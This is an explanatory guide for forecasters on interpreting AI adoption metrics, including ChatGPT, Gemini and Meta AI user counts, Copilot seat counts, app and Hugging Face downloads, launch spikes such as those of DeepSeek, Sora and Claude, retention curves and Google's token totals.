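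Growth rates are steadier when measured over longer intervals. ChatGPT's weekly users rose 43% from July 2025 to a year later, from 700 million to about a billion. From October 2025 to December 2026 they grew from 800 million to 1.2 billion, or 42% a year. Percentage growth has slowed since the period between August 2024 and July 2025, when weekly users grew 3.5-fold, and ChatGPT reached a billion later than OpenAI had planned. A forecaster extending the series should start from a rate of around 40% a year, consider how much further it might fall, and ignore monthly rates calculated from consecutive press releases.

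Even a good worldwide count of users may be a poor guide to adoption in one country. Epoch AI reports that India had more than twice as many ChatGPT users as the United States by late 2025. Growth there can raise the global total while American use barely changes. That seems to have happened in the second half of 2025, when ChatGPT grew from 700 million to 800 million weekly users but the share of US voters using AI tools at least once or twice a week stayed nearly flat. OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT*, which Epoch AI cites, found that 30% of internet users in high-income countries were using the chatbot weekly by mid-2025. Those countries have less room for new users than India does.

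### Why the billions don't compare

Several AI products have now reached a billion users by somebody's count.

| Count | Period | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT app, 1 billion (May 2026) | Month | The app only, as estimated by Sensor Tower |
| OpenAI, more than 1 billion (July 2026) | Not stated | ChatGPT, Codex and ChatGPT Work |
| ChatGPT, more than 1.2 billion (December 2026) | Week | ChatGPT |
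| Gemini, 1 billion (October 2026) | Month | The Gemini app |
| Meta AI, 1 billion (2025) | Month | An assistant built into WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram |

In late July, PYMNTS reported ChatGPT's nearly 1 billion weekly users alongside Gemini's 950 million monthly users. The two figures are close but not directly comparable, because a monthly count combines people who used the product every week with people who used it only once, without showing how many are in each group.

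We can estimate limits for Gemini's weekly count from its 950 million monthly users. If all of them used Gemini every week, the weekly count would also be 950 million. If each used it in only one week of the month, the weekly count would average about 220 million, because a month has about 4.3 weeks. The actual count is somewhere between these limits, a range far too wide to rank Gemini against ChatGPT.

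Gemini has since passed a billion users. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) gives the figure as monthly, which implies about 650 million a year before. *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (Xinhua, 2026) covers the same earnings announcement but says only that the app "had reached 1 billion users", so its readers can't tell that the count is monthly. User counts are worth checking against a second account, or the company's own words, before they go into a spreadsheet.

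Sensor Tower's estimate for ChatGPT is at least a monthly figure for an app, so it is a better match for Gemini's. But it shouldn't be used with OpenAI's weekly total to calculate how many monthly users come back every week, because the weekly total includes people who use ChatGPT in a browser, while the app estimate leaves out anyone who uses only the website. ChatGPT had between 900 million and a billion weekly users in May and an estimated billion monthly app users, which gives a ratio of at least 90%. Adding the website-only users to the monthly count would lower that ratio, perhaps by a lot.

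The best comparisons apply one method to both products. Epoch AI polled Americans about their chatbot use, using the past week as the period for every chatbot, and found about two-thirds as many Gemini users as ChatGPT users. Epoch AI also compared monthly users of both between August and November 2025, when Gemini's rose about 30% and ChatGPT's 5%. So Gemini had fewer users in the United States but was growing faster worldwide, which readers couldn't have learned from the conflicting headline totals.

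Meta AI's billion monthly users may include people who didn't mean to use it. Meta has put the assistant inside apps that an average of 3.64 billion people used every day in the third quarter of 2026, according to Veiga. If 5% of those people used the assistant by accident once a month, they would account for about 180 million monthly users. The 5% is invented, and nobody outside Meta knows the real share. Epoch AI, which calls the billion "alleged", found Meta AI far behind ChatGPT and Gemini in its US poll. The poll isn't conclusive, because WhatsApp is much more important in other countries and most of Meta AI's users could be there.

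Anyone forecasting a survey result should probably leave out Meta AI's total, because people who briefly encountered an assistant while messaging a friend may not remember it or may not call it "using AI". The total would be more useful for forecasting how many people encounter AI in any form.

### Measuring how much each user does

A user count says nothing about depth, and the simplest supplement is the ratio of daily to weekly users. If the average weekly user is active on *d* days of the week, then:

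average daily users ÷ weekly users = *d* ÷ 7

If a product has 10 million weekly users who are active on an average of 3.5 days a week, it has 5 million users on an average day, and the ratio of daily to weekly users is 50%. The ratio can't fall below 14%, or one day in seven, because everyone in the weekly count was active at least once. For a product that people use at work, a ratio near 70% would mean most of them use it every working day.

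Unlike a company's count of daily users, a survey's "daily" figure is usually the share of people who use AI every day. The Real-Time Population Survey found that 12% of US workers used generative AI at work daily and 35.2% at least once in the past week, a ratio of 34%. A company with the same users would report a higher ratio, because its count for any given day would also include some of the people who use AI less often. If "daily" means all five working days, the other weekly users (23.2% of workers) used AI on one to four days, so between 17% and 31% of the workforce used it on an average working day. The company's ratio would then be between 47% and 87%. Comparing a company's daily-to-weekly ratio with a survey's would make its customers seem to use AI more often than the survey's respondents, even if they were the same people.

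Messages per user give a finer measure. The July 2025 figures in OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT* work out to about 26 messages per user per week. Epoch AI notes that messages had grown faster than weekly users over the previous year, so the average per user had risen.

That rise is more impressive than it looks, because new users tend to lower the average. If 100 people each send 30 messages a week and 50 newcomers join who send 10 each, the average falls from 30 to about 23, although nobody has cut back. ChatGPT's average rose while its user base was growing very fast, so unless the newcomers were unusually heavy users, existing users must have been sending more. For the same reason, a falling average in a fast-growing product isn't good evidence of fading interest. Telling whether interest is fading requires figures for people who joined at the same time.

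Gemini's users also spent more time in the app. They averaged about 11 minutes a day in November 2025, up roughly 120% from March, which implies about 5 minutes a day in March. ChatGPT's average of 17 minutes had hardly changed. Because Gemini was gaining both users and time per user, a forecast based on its user count alone would have understated how fast its total use was growing.

#### The share who pay

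OpenAI has published enough to follow the paying share roughly. ChatGPT had 35 million consumer subscribers and 700 million weekly users in July 2025, a ratio of 5.0%. In February 2026 it had more than 50 million and 900 million, or about 5.6%. (These aren't strictly shares of weekly users, since some subscribers will have skipped the week in question.)

OpenAI announced more than 100 million paying users in December 2026. According to *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026), that total includes people on business plans, whereas February's 50 million covered only consumers. The two figures therefore don't show that the number of paying users doubled. OpenAI hasn't said how many of the 100 million are consumers.

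The February announcement allows a fairer comparison because, DoNews reports, OpenAI also claimed more than 9 million paying business users. Adding them to the 50 million consumers gives 59 million, so the paying total rose by about 70% rather than 100%. As a share of weekly users, it rose from 6.6% to 8.3%. All of these inputs are rounded minimums, so the increase could be somewhat larger or smaller, but it is big enough that paying users very probably grew faster than users overall.

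At the end of July, PYMNTS still reported "over 50 million" subscribers. Subscriptions might have stalled since February, or PYMNTS might have been repeating the old figure. A forecaster who treated it as a new measurement would have concluded that growth had stopped, only months before OpenAI announced 100 million.

#### Web visits that lag behind users

Visits to ChatGPT's website grew by about 50% between November 2024 and November 2025, according to figures that Epoch AI cites from the web analytics firm SimilarWeb. Weekly users roughly tripled over a similar period. Taken at face value, these figures mean that each user visited about half as often.

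Epoch AI suggests that people were moving to the phone app, which SimilarWeb's web figures don't cover. If visits per user stayed constant, the website's share of all visits must have halved, for example from 60% to 30%. That is a large shift for one year, but the app was the most downloaded in the world over nearly the same months. Messages per user had also been rising up to June 2025, and it would be odd for people to send more messages while visiting half as often. The shift to the app probably explains most of the gap.

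ChatGPT's weekly users have grown by half since October 2025, although its web traffic was flat from September to November of that year. Someone watching only web traffic might have forecast a plateau in adoption. Outsiders can get traffic data without waiting for a company announcement, but the data are a reliable signal only if the split between web and app use is stable, which it seldom is for a young product.

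### From buying a licence to using it

A paid seat becomes adoption only after several steps. The employer buys a licence, an administrator assigns it to a worker, and the worker opens the tool. Some workers then use it every week. When the contract ends, the employer decides whether to renew.

Suppose a company buys 1,000 seats, assigns 900 of them, and finds that 700 people open the tool and 400 use it weekly. The vendor reports 1,000 seats, but only the 400 weekly users count as adoption. If the company then renews only 600 seats, the vendor's count falls by 40%, but all 400 regular users can keep using the tool. Seat counts can therefore rise or fall while use stays the same.

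Microsoft 365 Copilot is the largest example with a published seat count. Microsoft reported over 30 million paid seats in July 2026. The total had been 20 million a quarter earlier, according to the advisory firm Directions on Microsoft (2026). Microsoft gave no new number with its next results, in October (Millward, 2026, *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*), so the July figure remains the latest.

Thirty million is about 7% of Microsoft's more than 450 million commercial Microsoft 365 seats, according to Directions on Microsoft. *Microsoft Cloud Powers FY27 Q1 Results* (Redmond, 2026) gives 470 million paid seats for October, which would lower the share to 6.4% if Copilot had not grown since July. Total seats are an imperfect denominator. Microsoft says they are growing mainly through small businesses and frontline workers, such as shop staff and nurses, many of whom may have little use for an assistant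 in Word. These added seats can hold down Copilot's share even while it spreads through offices.

Counting firms gives a very different impression from counting seats. Rajesh Jha, a Microsoft executive, told investors that the share of Fortune 500 companies with Copilot had risen from 70% to 90%. A company can count towards that 90% without giving Copilot to most of its staff, so paid seats are the better measure for forecasting adoption among workers.

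#### How large contracts move the total

Decisions by a few large organisations can make seat counts jump. On the July call, Microsoft named 14 organisations with very large deployments. NHS England was rolling out Copilot to 505,000 staff, and EY had deployed a software bundle that includes Copilot to 400,000. KPMG was extending it across a workforce of 276,000, HSBC had committed to 200,000 seats, and ten others had each bought at least 60,000.

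Those 14 add up to about 2 million seats, equal to a fifth of the 10 million that Copilot gained in the quarter, though some were expansions and it isn't clear that all 14 fell within those three months. Management teams bought these seats for their staff, so the 2 million seats reflect only 14 separate decisions to buy, and they don't show how many employees went on to use AI.

A seat bought at a discount or as part of a bundle is weaker evidence of demand than one bought at full price. Directions on Microsoft reports that many customers get 20% to 40% off the list price of $30 per user per month. E7, the bundle that EY chose, combines Copilot with security and identity software, and a firm might buy it mostly for the other software.

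#### What is known about use of Copilot seats

Microsoft has published several indicators of use, nearly all encouraging. Conversations per user almost doubled in the year to July 2026. Millward reports that daily users grew nearly 50% between the July and October announcements and more than fivefold in a year. Jha said that in an earlier period daily engagement had more than doubled for two quarters running.

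None of these figures gives the share of seats in use. A fivefold rise in daily users could take a product from 2% of its seats to 10%, or from 15% to 75%. The daily users also may not all be seat holders. Microsoft said in July that it would merge its consumer and workplace Copilots into a single app during the following quarter, so the later growth figure may cover both.

Two other statements from the July call come closer. Microsoft calls a customer's usage "high" when more than 80% of its users are active in a month, and says that the time from deployment to that level has dropped from months to days. This is good evidence that some employers quickly get most of their staff to open Copilot. It doesn't show how many customers ever reach the threshold, and being active once a month is far less than regular use.

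Microsoft also says that average weekly engagement is "on par with Outlook and Teams". The average may cover only people who use Copilot, in which case it would show that they use it heavily but not how many of them there are. If it instead means that the typical seat holder uses Copilot as often as email, that would be remarkable. Together, the indicators make it likely that use per seat has risen. A careful estimate of Copilot's weekly users would still be wide, perhaps from 12 million, if 40% of seats are used weekly, to 24 million, if 80% are.

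Renewals would narrow that range, because an employer whose staff have ignored a tool for a year has good reason to cut back. But a third of Copilot's seats were new in the quarter before the July announcement. On one-year contracts, those seats won't come up for renewal until the spring of 2027. Until then, growth in the total will mostly reflect new sales.

Seats may also become a less complete measure of depth of use, because two firms with the same number of seats could soon differ greatly in how much they use AI. Microsoft has started charging for some agent work by usage, through credits on top of the seat price, and the number of Copilot customers using these credits grew more than 75% in the quarter to September.

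#### ChatGPT's business seats

The last separate figure for ChatGPT's paying business users is 9 million, from February 2026. December's total of 100 million combines them with consumer subscriptions, so it can't be used to update that figure. If consumer subscriptions had stayed at 50 million, business users would have had to grow more than fivefold to make up the rest, and it seems much likelier that both groups grew.

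Chatterji and colleagues found that larger firms show less ChatGPT use per employee. If Copilot follows the same pattern, and most new seats come from contracts with very large employers, then each new seat may represent less use than the older ones did, and seats may grow faster than use.

### Work use that seats miss

Counts of paid seats make adoption at work look higher than it is when seats go unused, and lower when people use their own accounts, which many seem to do.

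Epoch AI concludes that a substantial share of AI use at work happens on workers' own initiative, through free or personal accounts. The size of that share depends on how many of the people who weren't sure whether their employer provided a chatbot actually had access to one. Out of every 100 weekly users in its poll, 36 had used AI for work, about 18 knew they had access through their job, and another 18 weren't sure. If none of the unsure people had access, at least 18 of the 36 who used AI for work, or half, relied on tools their employer hadn't supplied. If all of them had access, the 36 people with an employer's chatbot could in principle be the same 36 who used AI for work.

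The second possibility is hard to believe. It requires that everyone with access used AI for work and that half of them didn't know where their chatbot came from. Some people whose employer provides one tool will also prefer another they pay for themselves. The true share working outside their employer's licences is probably closer to half than to zero, at least in the United States in late 2025.

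Seat counts also probably miss some kinds of workers more than others. In the same poll, 34.6% of people with office jobs used AI for work, compared with 25.8% of those in manual jobs that don't involve customers, a smaller difference than Epoch AI expected. But employers presumably buy most of their seats for people at desks, so a warehouse worker who uses ChatGPT on a phone to ask about a machine fault would be missing from seat counts even if a survey of workers included them.

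Both errors fit into one equation:

weekly users at work = seats × share of seats in weekly use + weekly users without a seat

The last term matters most when seats are growing quickly. Here is an invented firm with 1,000 employees that expands its licence after a year.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Seats | 300 | 700 |
| Seat holders who use AI weekly | 180 | 380 |
| Weekly users without a seat | 120 | 20 |
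| All weekly users | 300 | 400 |

In the first year the seat count happens to be exactly right, because 120 idle seats cancel out 120 people with their own accounts. By the second year it is far too high. Seats have grown by 133% but weekly users by only 33%, because many of the new licences went to people who already used AI and others went to people who still don't use it.

Employers don't always buy seats before staff form habits, so seats don't always lead adoption. Workers like the 100 in the example who moved from a personal account to a company one had formed the habit a year before they got a seat. A boom in seat sales could therefore partly reflect adoption that surveys of workers have already picked up. A forecaster predicting such a survey should expect it to rise by much less than seats do, and should look for evidence of how many new seat holders were using AI before their employer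 paid for it.

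## Using downloads and discounting launch spikes

Downloads are often the earliest sign that an app is spreading, but they are weak evidence of adoption because a free download takes only a few seconds. After a launch spike, a forecaster has to judge how many of the new users will stay.

### What an app download records

A download means someone fetched an app from a store. Apple and Google have the exact numbers but publish only chart rankings and, on Google Play, broad bands such as "1B+". Most download figures in the press are therefore estimates by outside firms such as Sensor Tower, Apptopia and Appfigures.

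These firms start with developers who share their real counts. They match the counts to the apps' chart positions and fit a curve, which gives an estimate for every other app on the chart. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the top app in a country gets 200,000 downloads a day and the tenth gets 40,000. One curve through those two points is:

downloads = 200,000 ÷ rank^0.7

The method gives about 65,000 downloads for the app in fifth place. It is probably least reliable at the very top, because the first-place app can get several times as many downloads on a busy day as on a quiet one.

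Firms also estimate active users from panels of people whose app use they can observe. Muppidi reports in *ChatGPT Nears 900 Million Weekly Active Users But Gemini is Catching Up* that Sensor Tower says it tracks 5 million consumers. The firm scales the panel up to the whole population, so the estimate leaves out any group that the panel misses.

An app can top one store's chart without having the most downloads overall. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) reported that Anthropic's chatbot Claude overtook ChatGPT on 28 February 2026 to become first in US app downloads. Apptopia's monthly brief *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) estimated that ChatGPT had more US downloads that day. Both can be right, because Claude led only Apple's chart. Two days later, Claude was fifth on Google Play and ChatGPT was second, according to Fortune (2026).

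Estimated levels can also be badly off. In Apptopia's April 2026 brief, DeepSeek's 114,000 daily users were about 1% of the US total for seven leading chatbot apps. That implies a total of about 11 million, of which ChatGPT's 38.7% share would be a little over 4 million. But in Epoch AI's November 2025 poll, 35% of registered voters, or tens of millions of people, had used ChatGPT in the past week. Some of them use the website instead of the app or skip most days, but that can hardly explain the gap. Estimates like these are better for following one app over time than for counting its users.

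### Why downloads outnumber users

Download counts may include the same person twice if they reinstall an app or put it on both a phone and a tablet. Apple's reports to developers separate first-time downloads from repeat downloads by the same account, but publishers of download estimates often don't say whether they include repeats. Phone makers can also preinstall an app, so some people have it without asking for it. Advertisements bring in others who download the app and soon lose interest.

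ChatGPT's app had 1.9 billion downloads between October 2024 and September 2025, according to Epoch AI. Over a slightly longer period, ChatGPT's weekly users grew by about 600 million, from 200 million in August 2024 to 800 million in October 2025. That is at least three downloads for each added weekly user, even if they all came through the app. But early in 2025, only 175 million of ChatGPT's 400 million weekly users were on the mobile app, according to Sensor Tower estimates in a16z's *The Top 100 Gen AI Consumer Apps*. If the same proportion of new users came through the app, there were about seven downloads for each new app user.

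Some of these people already used ChatGPT on the website and just added the app, so their downloads didn't change the number of users. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that two-thirds or more of the group gave up on ChatGPT.

Downloads also measure arrivals, while a user count measures everyone who is there. The two are linked by a simple equation:

users next month = users this month × share who stay + downloads × share who become users

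An app can keep growing while its downloads fall. For example, if an app has 100 million users and 5% leave each month, it loses 5 million. If a fifth of downloads produce a new user, 40 million downloads a month add 8 million users. If downloads drop by a quarter to 30 million, they still add 6 million, which is more than the 5 million who leave.

*GenAI Chatbots* (Blacker, 2026) reports that worldwide downloads of the most popular chatbot apps were about 2% lower in July 2026 than a year earlier, the first such fall. ChatGPT's weekly users rose by roughly 43% over the same period. The research firm AppMagic estimates that the top ten AI apps' monthly downloads fell about 14% between January and July while their revenue rose 68%, as reported in 凤凰网's *Claude移动端7月收入9720万美元，同比增幅近1200%* (2026). Falling downloads are a reason to expect slower user growth, but they don't show that adoption is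 shrinking.

### Downloads of open models and software packages

Open models are AI models that anyone can download and run on their own computers. Most public data on them come from Hugging Face, a website that hosts more than two million models. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, its servers count requests for particular "query files" in each model's folder, so that fetching a model in twenty pieces doesn't count as twenty downloads. But according to the site's *Hub documentation*, the download figures don't remove repeats by the same user. A program that requests a model every night can add hundreds of downloads a year without anyone using the model.

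Much of the traffic seems to be of this kind. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, studied five years of Hugging Face's download logs and found a disproportionate number of downloads for models released before 2023. They attribute this to outdated software that keeps loading the models. For example, automated tests for vLLM, a program for running language models, download a small model called OPT-125M, which few people use.

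Longpre and colleagues corrected their download counts by counting at most one download per user per day and, for many of their results, only downloads within a year of a model's creation. The one-year limit removes a lot of automated traffic, but it also removes real use of old models. The most downloaded model in July 2026 was all-MiniLM-L6-v2, with 255 million downloads (Friedman 2026, *Reading Hugging Face’s Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*). This small model converts text into numbers for search and similar tasks, and plenty of working software may still depend on it.

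Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, instead filtered abnormal spikes out of each model's daily downloads, but only up to July 2025. They used unfiltered counts from August onwards. Their headline growth, from 339 million cumulative downloads in March 2025 to 2.04 billion a year later, therefore compares a filtered figure with a partly unfiltered one, so growth was surely fast but perhaps not quite sixfold.

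Downloads can also understate use. A company may download a model once and run it on thousands of machines, or get it from a copy on another server, where Hugging Face can't count the download. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash went from nothing to 27% of the open-model tokens that Lambert and Brand tracked on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, with no matching rise in downloads. Lambert and Brand still find that downloads and other measures of use follow the same broad trends. This supports using downloads to compare regions or large model families, but not to rank individual models by use.

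Hugging Face's "all-time" download counts can also fall. In June 2026, the count for Qwen3.5-4B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, fell from 19.7 million to 18.0 million in five days. *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* (2026), a forum thread, records similar falls for two other models and a reply from Hugging Face staff that this was a known issue. Calculating daily downloads by subtracting each total from the next would have given negative numbers.

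Hugging Face changed how it counts dataset downloads in September 2024. It used to count each time a particular piece of software loaded a dataset. According to its documentation, it now counts all the files one internet address fetches within five minutes as a single download. Counting methods for software packages change too. HashiCorp's *How We Count Downloads in the Public Terraform Registry* describes a new counter for add-ons to Terraform, a program that sets up servers. Every request from Terraform's "init" command now counts, and automated builds may run that command many times a day. A forecaster should split a series where the counting method changes, as they would when a survey question is reworded.

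### Four launches and what followed

App downloads usually involve a person, but a surge of interest can distort the counts just as much. In the table, "later" means two months to more than a year after the peak.

| Launch | Before | Around the peak | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, US | App new in January 2025 | About 2 million downloads by February 2025 | About 1% of daily chatbot app users in March 2026 |
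| DeepSeek, China | App new in January 2025 | 81 million downloads a month and 187 million monthly users, early 2025 | 22.6 million downloads a month and 170 million monthly users, next quarter |
| ChatGPT's image generator | Under 400 million weekly users in January 2025 | 5 million daily app users gained per day, late March 2025 | 700 million weekly users in July 2025 |
| Sora | Launched 30 September 2025 | 3.2 million downloads in November | 1.2 million downloads in January 2026 |
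| Claude, US | About 2.5 million downloads in February 2026 | 7.4 million in March | 3.2 million in August |

Daily visits to the website of DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot company, rose from 88,200 on 9 November 2024 to 8.2 million on 25 January 2025, according to TechRadar's *Exponential growth but for how long*. Sensor Tower (2025) estimated that DeepSeek's app passed 23 million downloads in its first 19 days, more than twice as many as ChatGPT's app had in its first 19 days.

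DeepSeek's surge faded in the United States, where Apptopia estimates that its daily app users fell by 36% between September 2025 and March 2026. By then it was a very minor product there. In China, most of its users stayed. Tech Edition cites the research firm QuestMobile, which found that average monthly downloads there fell 72% in a single quarter of 2025 while monthly users fell only 9%. Downloads alone would have wrongly suggested that DeepSeek was collapsing in China.

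OpenAI added a new image generator to ChatGPT in late March 2025. The app gained an average of 1.2 million daily users per day that quarter, with a peak of 5 million per day in late March, according to *Three Strategic Bets on AI’s Future* (Cohen, Hage-Youssef and colleagues, 2026). The timing suggests that the image generator caused the peak, although the study doesn't isolate its effect. Download growth slowed after April, according to Apptopia data reported in *ChatGPT’s mobile app is seeing slowing download growth and daily use* (2025). ChatGPT still kept adding users for the rest of the year.

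Sora, OpenAI's app for making and sharing AI videos, started almost as well. 9to5Mac reported that it had 56,000 US installs on its first day despite requiring an invitation, compared with 81,000 for ChatGPT's app. Sora reached a million downloads in five days.

The later decline was hard to see at first because OpenAI released an Android version in November. Total downloads rose to 3.2 million that month, but Appfigures data in Sherwood News imply that iPhone downloads had dropped from nearly 2.7 million in October to fewer than 2 million a month by the end of the year. Total downloads then fell 32% in December and 45% in January, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's Sora app loses its steam just months after a terrific launch*. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* reports that daily users peaked at about a million and then fell by more than half.

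OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would close Sora. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) cites the company's need for computing power as a reason, so the closure doesn't reflect demand alone. The app still had 4.7 million monthly users that month, according to Bloomberg's *The AI Video Apps Gaining Ground After OpenAI’s Sora Shutdown* (2026).

Claude's surge followed a public dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over military use of AI. At the peak, Fortune reported that daily sign-ups had quadrupled since the start of the year, while free active users had risen by just over 60%. US downloads nearly tripled in March, then fell to 57% below their high by August. Daily users kept rising until June, three months after downloads peaked. According to Apptopia's September 2026 brief, daily users in August were 12.4% below their June peak but still at least ten times their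 level at the start of the year.

#### What the lasting spikes had in common

The launches whose gains lasted brought people to products with many other uses. Someone who opened ChatGPT to make a cartoon of their dog could come back for help with a letter, whereas Sora offered little besides videos. DeepSeek's different outcomes in the US and China suggest that competition matters too, since ChatGPT was available in the US but not officially in China.

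Claude's churn, the share of users who stop using the app, had also fallen before the surge, from 55% in August 2025 to 36% in February 2026 by Apptopia's estimate. Apptopia credits Claude's rise largely to a better product and paid app-install campaigns, and notes that downloads had been climbing since late January. The dispute with the Pentagon probably sped up growth that was already under way. Four launches are too few to prove a rule, but a forecaster can check retention from just before a spike while the spike is still happening.

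After a launch spike, an app can keep gaining monthly users even if relatively few of them open it on a given day. Gemini's downloads rose 373% after Google released an image model called Nano Banana in August 2025. Fortune (2026) reported 750 million monthly users early the next year, up from 650 million a quarter before. But Cohen and colleagues estimate that only 17% of the app's monthly users opened it on a given day in December, compared with 43.5% for ChatGPT.

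### Estimating how many newcomers will stay

The best correction for a spike is to group users by when they joined and follow each group separately. Total users hide what is happening, because new arrivals can replace those who leave. Total users in any month are the sum of what remains of every group:

active users = (people who joined this month) + (last month's joiners × share still active after 1 month) + (the previous month's × share still active after 2 months) + …

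The shares form a retention curve, which usually drops steeply at first and then flattens. The forecaster wants to know where it will settle.

Suppose a new feature brings an app 10 million more new users than usual, and 50% of them are active after one month, 38% after two and 32% after three. The share fell by 12 points and then by 6, half as much. If the losses keep halving, the remaining ones will be 3 points, 1.5 points and so on, for a total of 6. The share would then settle at 32 − 6 = 26%, or 2.6 million lasting users.

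That calculation assumes that the curve levels off. Another common shape keeps falling, more and more slowly, and it fits the same three readings equally well:

| Months after joining | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curve that levels off: 26% + 48% × 0.5^months | 50% | 38% | 32% | 27% | 26% |
| Curve that keeps falling: 50% ÷ months^0.41 | 50% | 38% | 32% | 24% | 18% |

After a year, the feature will have added either 2.6 million or 1.8 million users, and in both cases most of the 10 million will have left. Three months of data aren't enough to tell which figure is right, so the forecast should cover both.

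Outsiders seldom see a full retention curve, but they can sometimes find one point on it. Six-month retention of new users of Claude's website rose from 25% to 45%, according to *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds* (Rijo, 2026). Claude's US app had nearly 5 million more downloads in March 2026 than in February. If each extra download were a new user, about 1.2 million would remain after six months at 25% retention and about 2.2 million at 45%.

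Both results may be too high. Some of the downloads were reinstalls, and people who arrive because of a news story may be less committed than those who arrive at other times. The rates also come from the website rather than the app. Still, retention deserves as much attention as the size of a spike, because the change from 25% to 45% leaves 80% more users from the same number of newcomers.

#### How long to wait

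Ninety days is a reasonable time to wait before revising a trend estimate. Sora's total downloads were still rising in its second month, so a 30-day rule would have missed its decline. The drop was clear by the end of the third month, whereas Claude was still gaining daily users three months into its surge.

First-week downloads can also be a poor guide to how open models will rank later. Lambert and Brand divide a model's downloads at a given age by the tenth-highest total among models of similar size at the same age. They compare models of similar size because small models always get more downloads. A score of 1 means the model matches the tenth-highest total. MiniMax M2.1, a Chinese model, scored 4.2 a week after release and 0.8 after 90 days, while Kimi K2.5, another Chinese model, rose from 1.6 to 9.6 over the same period.

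Until 90-day retention data is available, a forecaster can keep the old growth rate and add a range for the newcomers who might stay. The data should narrow that range, and a second check at six months can show whether retention is still falling. The growth rate should change only if people are still joining faster than before the spike, or staying longer. A forecast that will be scored within the 90 days should also include people who are about to leave, because the metric used for scoring may count them.

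### Two ways to misread a peak

Fitting a growth rate through a peak assumes that a single jump will repeat every month. Claude's daily US app users rose 167% in March 2026, which took its share of daily chatbot app users to 10%. Apptopia's head of research warned that the jump "looks like a step function, not a trend line". Two more months of 167% growth would have multiplied Claude's users sevenfold and, in a market of the same size, given it about 70% of them. Its actual share in May was roughly 17%, according to Apptopia's June 2026 brief.

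Averaging over many launches doesn't remove the problem. Cohen and colleagues looked at 15 major launches and found that total daily users of seven AI apps grew by an average of 13.7% in the 30 days after each one. At that pace, the market would grow almost fivefold in a year. But some of the 30-day periods overlap, so the average counts some growth more than once, and it leaves out months without a launch.

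Ignoring every spike can be just as big a mistake. A forecaster who dismissed the March spike as a fluke would have predicted that Claude's share would stay near its February level of 4%, less than a quarter of its share in May. AI companies release new models so often that removing every launch from the data could also remove much of the real growth.

A lasting spike for one product may add little to national adoption. While Claude's daily users rose 167%, the US chatbot app market grew 5%. Two-thirds of Claude's app users in May also used ChatGPT, so many of them were already AI users when they tried Claude. Surveys by Epoch AI and the polling firm Ipsos found that 3.0% of American adults used Claude weekly in early March, 4.4% in mid-March and 4.3% in early April. Even if all the additional users had been new to AI, they would have raised the share of adults using AI by at most 1.4 percentage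 points.

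## Turning token counts into a measure of use

Google's AI models processed more than 3.2 quadrillion (3,200 trillion) tokens a month in May 2026, about 330 times as many as two years earlier. No survey measure or user count has grown nearly as fast. Token totals could be a good signal of depth of use, but a forecaster first has to allow for the rising number of tokens each task needs.

### What goes into a token count

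A model reads input tokens and writes output tokens. Besides what the user typed, the input can include the developer's instructions, attached documents, web pages and the whole conversation so far. The output can include reasoning tokens, which a reasoning model produces while working out its answer and which users mostly don't see. Images, audio and video become tokens too.

Repeated input matters most for agents, which call a model again and again to finish one task. Each call usually sends the whole history. Suppose an agent's first call contains 5,000 tokens of input, every later call adds 2,000, and the model writes 500 tokens each time. Over 20 calls:

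input = 20 × 5,000 + 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 19) = 480,000

output = 20 × 500 = 10,000

Of those 490,000 tokens, 437,000 are input that the model had already read. AI companies often store such text in a cache to save computing, and they charge less for it. Google charges 90% less for cached input to its Gemini 3.5 Flash model, according to *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026), a review by the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis. A company that counts cached tokens would report 490,000 for this task, and one that leaves them out would report 53,000.

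The amount of text in a token can also change. A tokenizer is the software that splits text into tokens, and a new one may split the same paragraph into more of them. In *Gemini 3.5 Flash*, Willison estimates that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 costs about 1.46 times as much as the previous version after accounting for its new tokenizer.

Some tokens come from features that people didn't ask for. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in *I/O 2026* (2026) that AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's search results, had more than 2.5 billion monthly users. Someone who looks up a train time and scrolls past the summary adds to the token total, but probably wouldn't tell a pollster that they had used AI.

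### The slowdown in Google's totals

Google has published the longest series of monthly token totals. The first two figures come from *Google I/O 2025* (Pichai, 2025), the third from Google (2025), the fourth from Pichai's remarks on an October 2025 earnings call, and the last from his 2026 speech.

| Date | Tokens per month | Average monthly growth since the previous figure | Growth if that pace lasted a year |
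|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 9.7 trillion | – | – |
| May 2025 | 480 trillion | 38% | 49× |
| July 2025 | 980 trillion | 43% | 72× |
| October 2025 | 1,300 trillion | 10% | 3.1× |
| May 2026 | 3,200 trillion | 14% | 4.7× |

Each annual rate is the growth factor between two figures, raised to the number of such intervals in a year. For example, tokens grew 1.33-fold in the three months to October 2025, and four such quarters would multiply them by 1.33⁴, or about 3.1.

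Growth slowed abruptly in the second half of 2025. Pichai's October remarks accurately described "more than 20x growth in a year", but most of that growth came before the slowdown. Twentyfold growth implies about 65 trillion tokens a month in October 2024. The monthly total then rose about 15-fold in the nine months to July 2025 and by only a third in the next three. On a logarithmic scale, those last three months accounted for about 9% of the year's growth, compared with 25% at a steady pace.

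The investor Tunguz noticed the change at the time. Google's monthly token total grew by 250 trillion a month between May and July, then by 107 trillion a month between July and October. The monthly increase later recovered to about 270 trillion, but percentage growth stayed far below its earlier pace.

The exact growth rates depend on how the figures are dated. Google announced the 980 trillion in July, but The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* dates it to June. If the 980 trillion is for June and the 1.3 quadrillion is for October, the annual growth rate between them is 2.3× instead of 3.1×. The slowdown is large enough to appear with either date.

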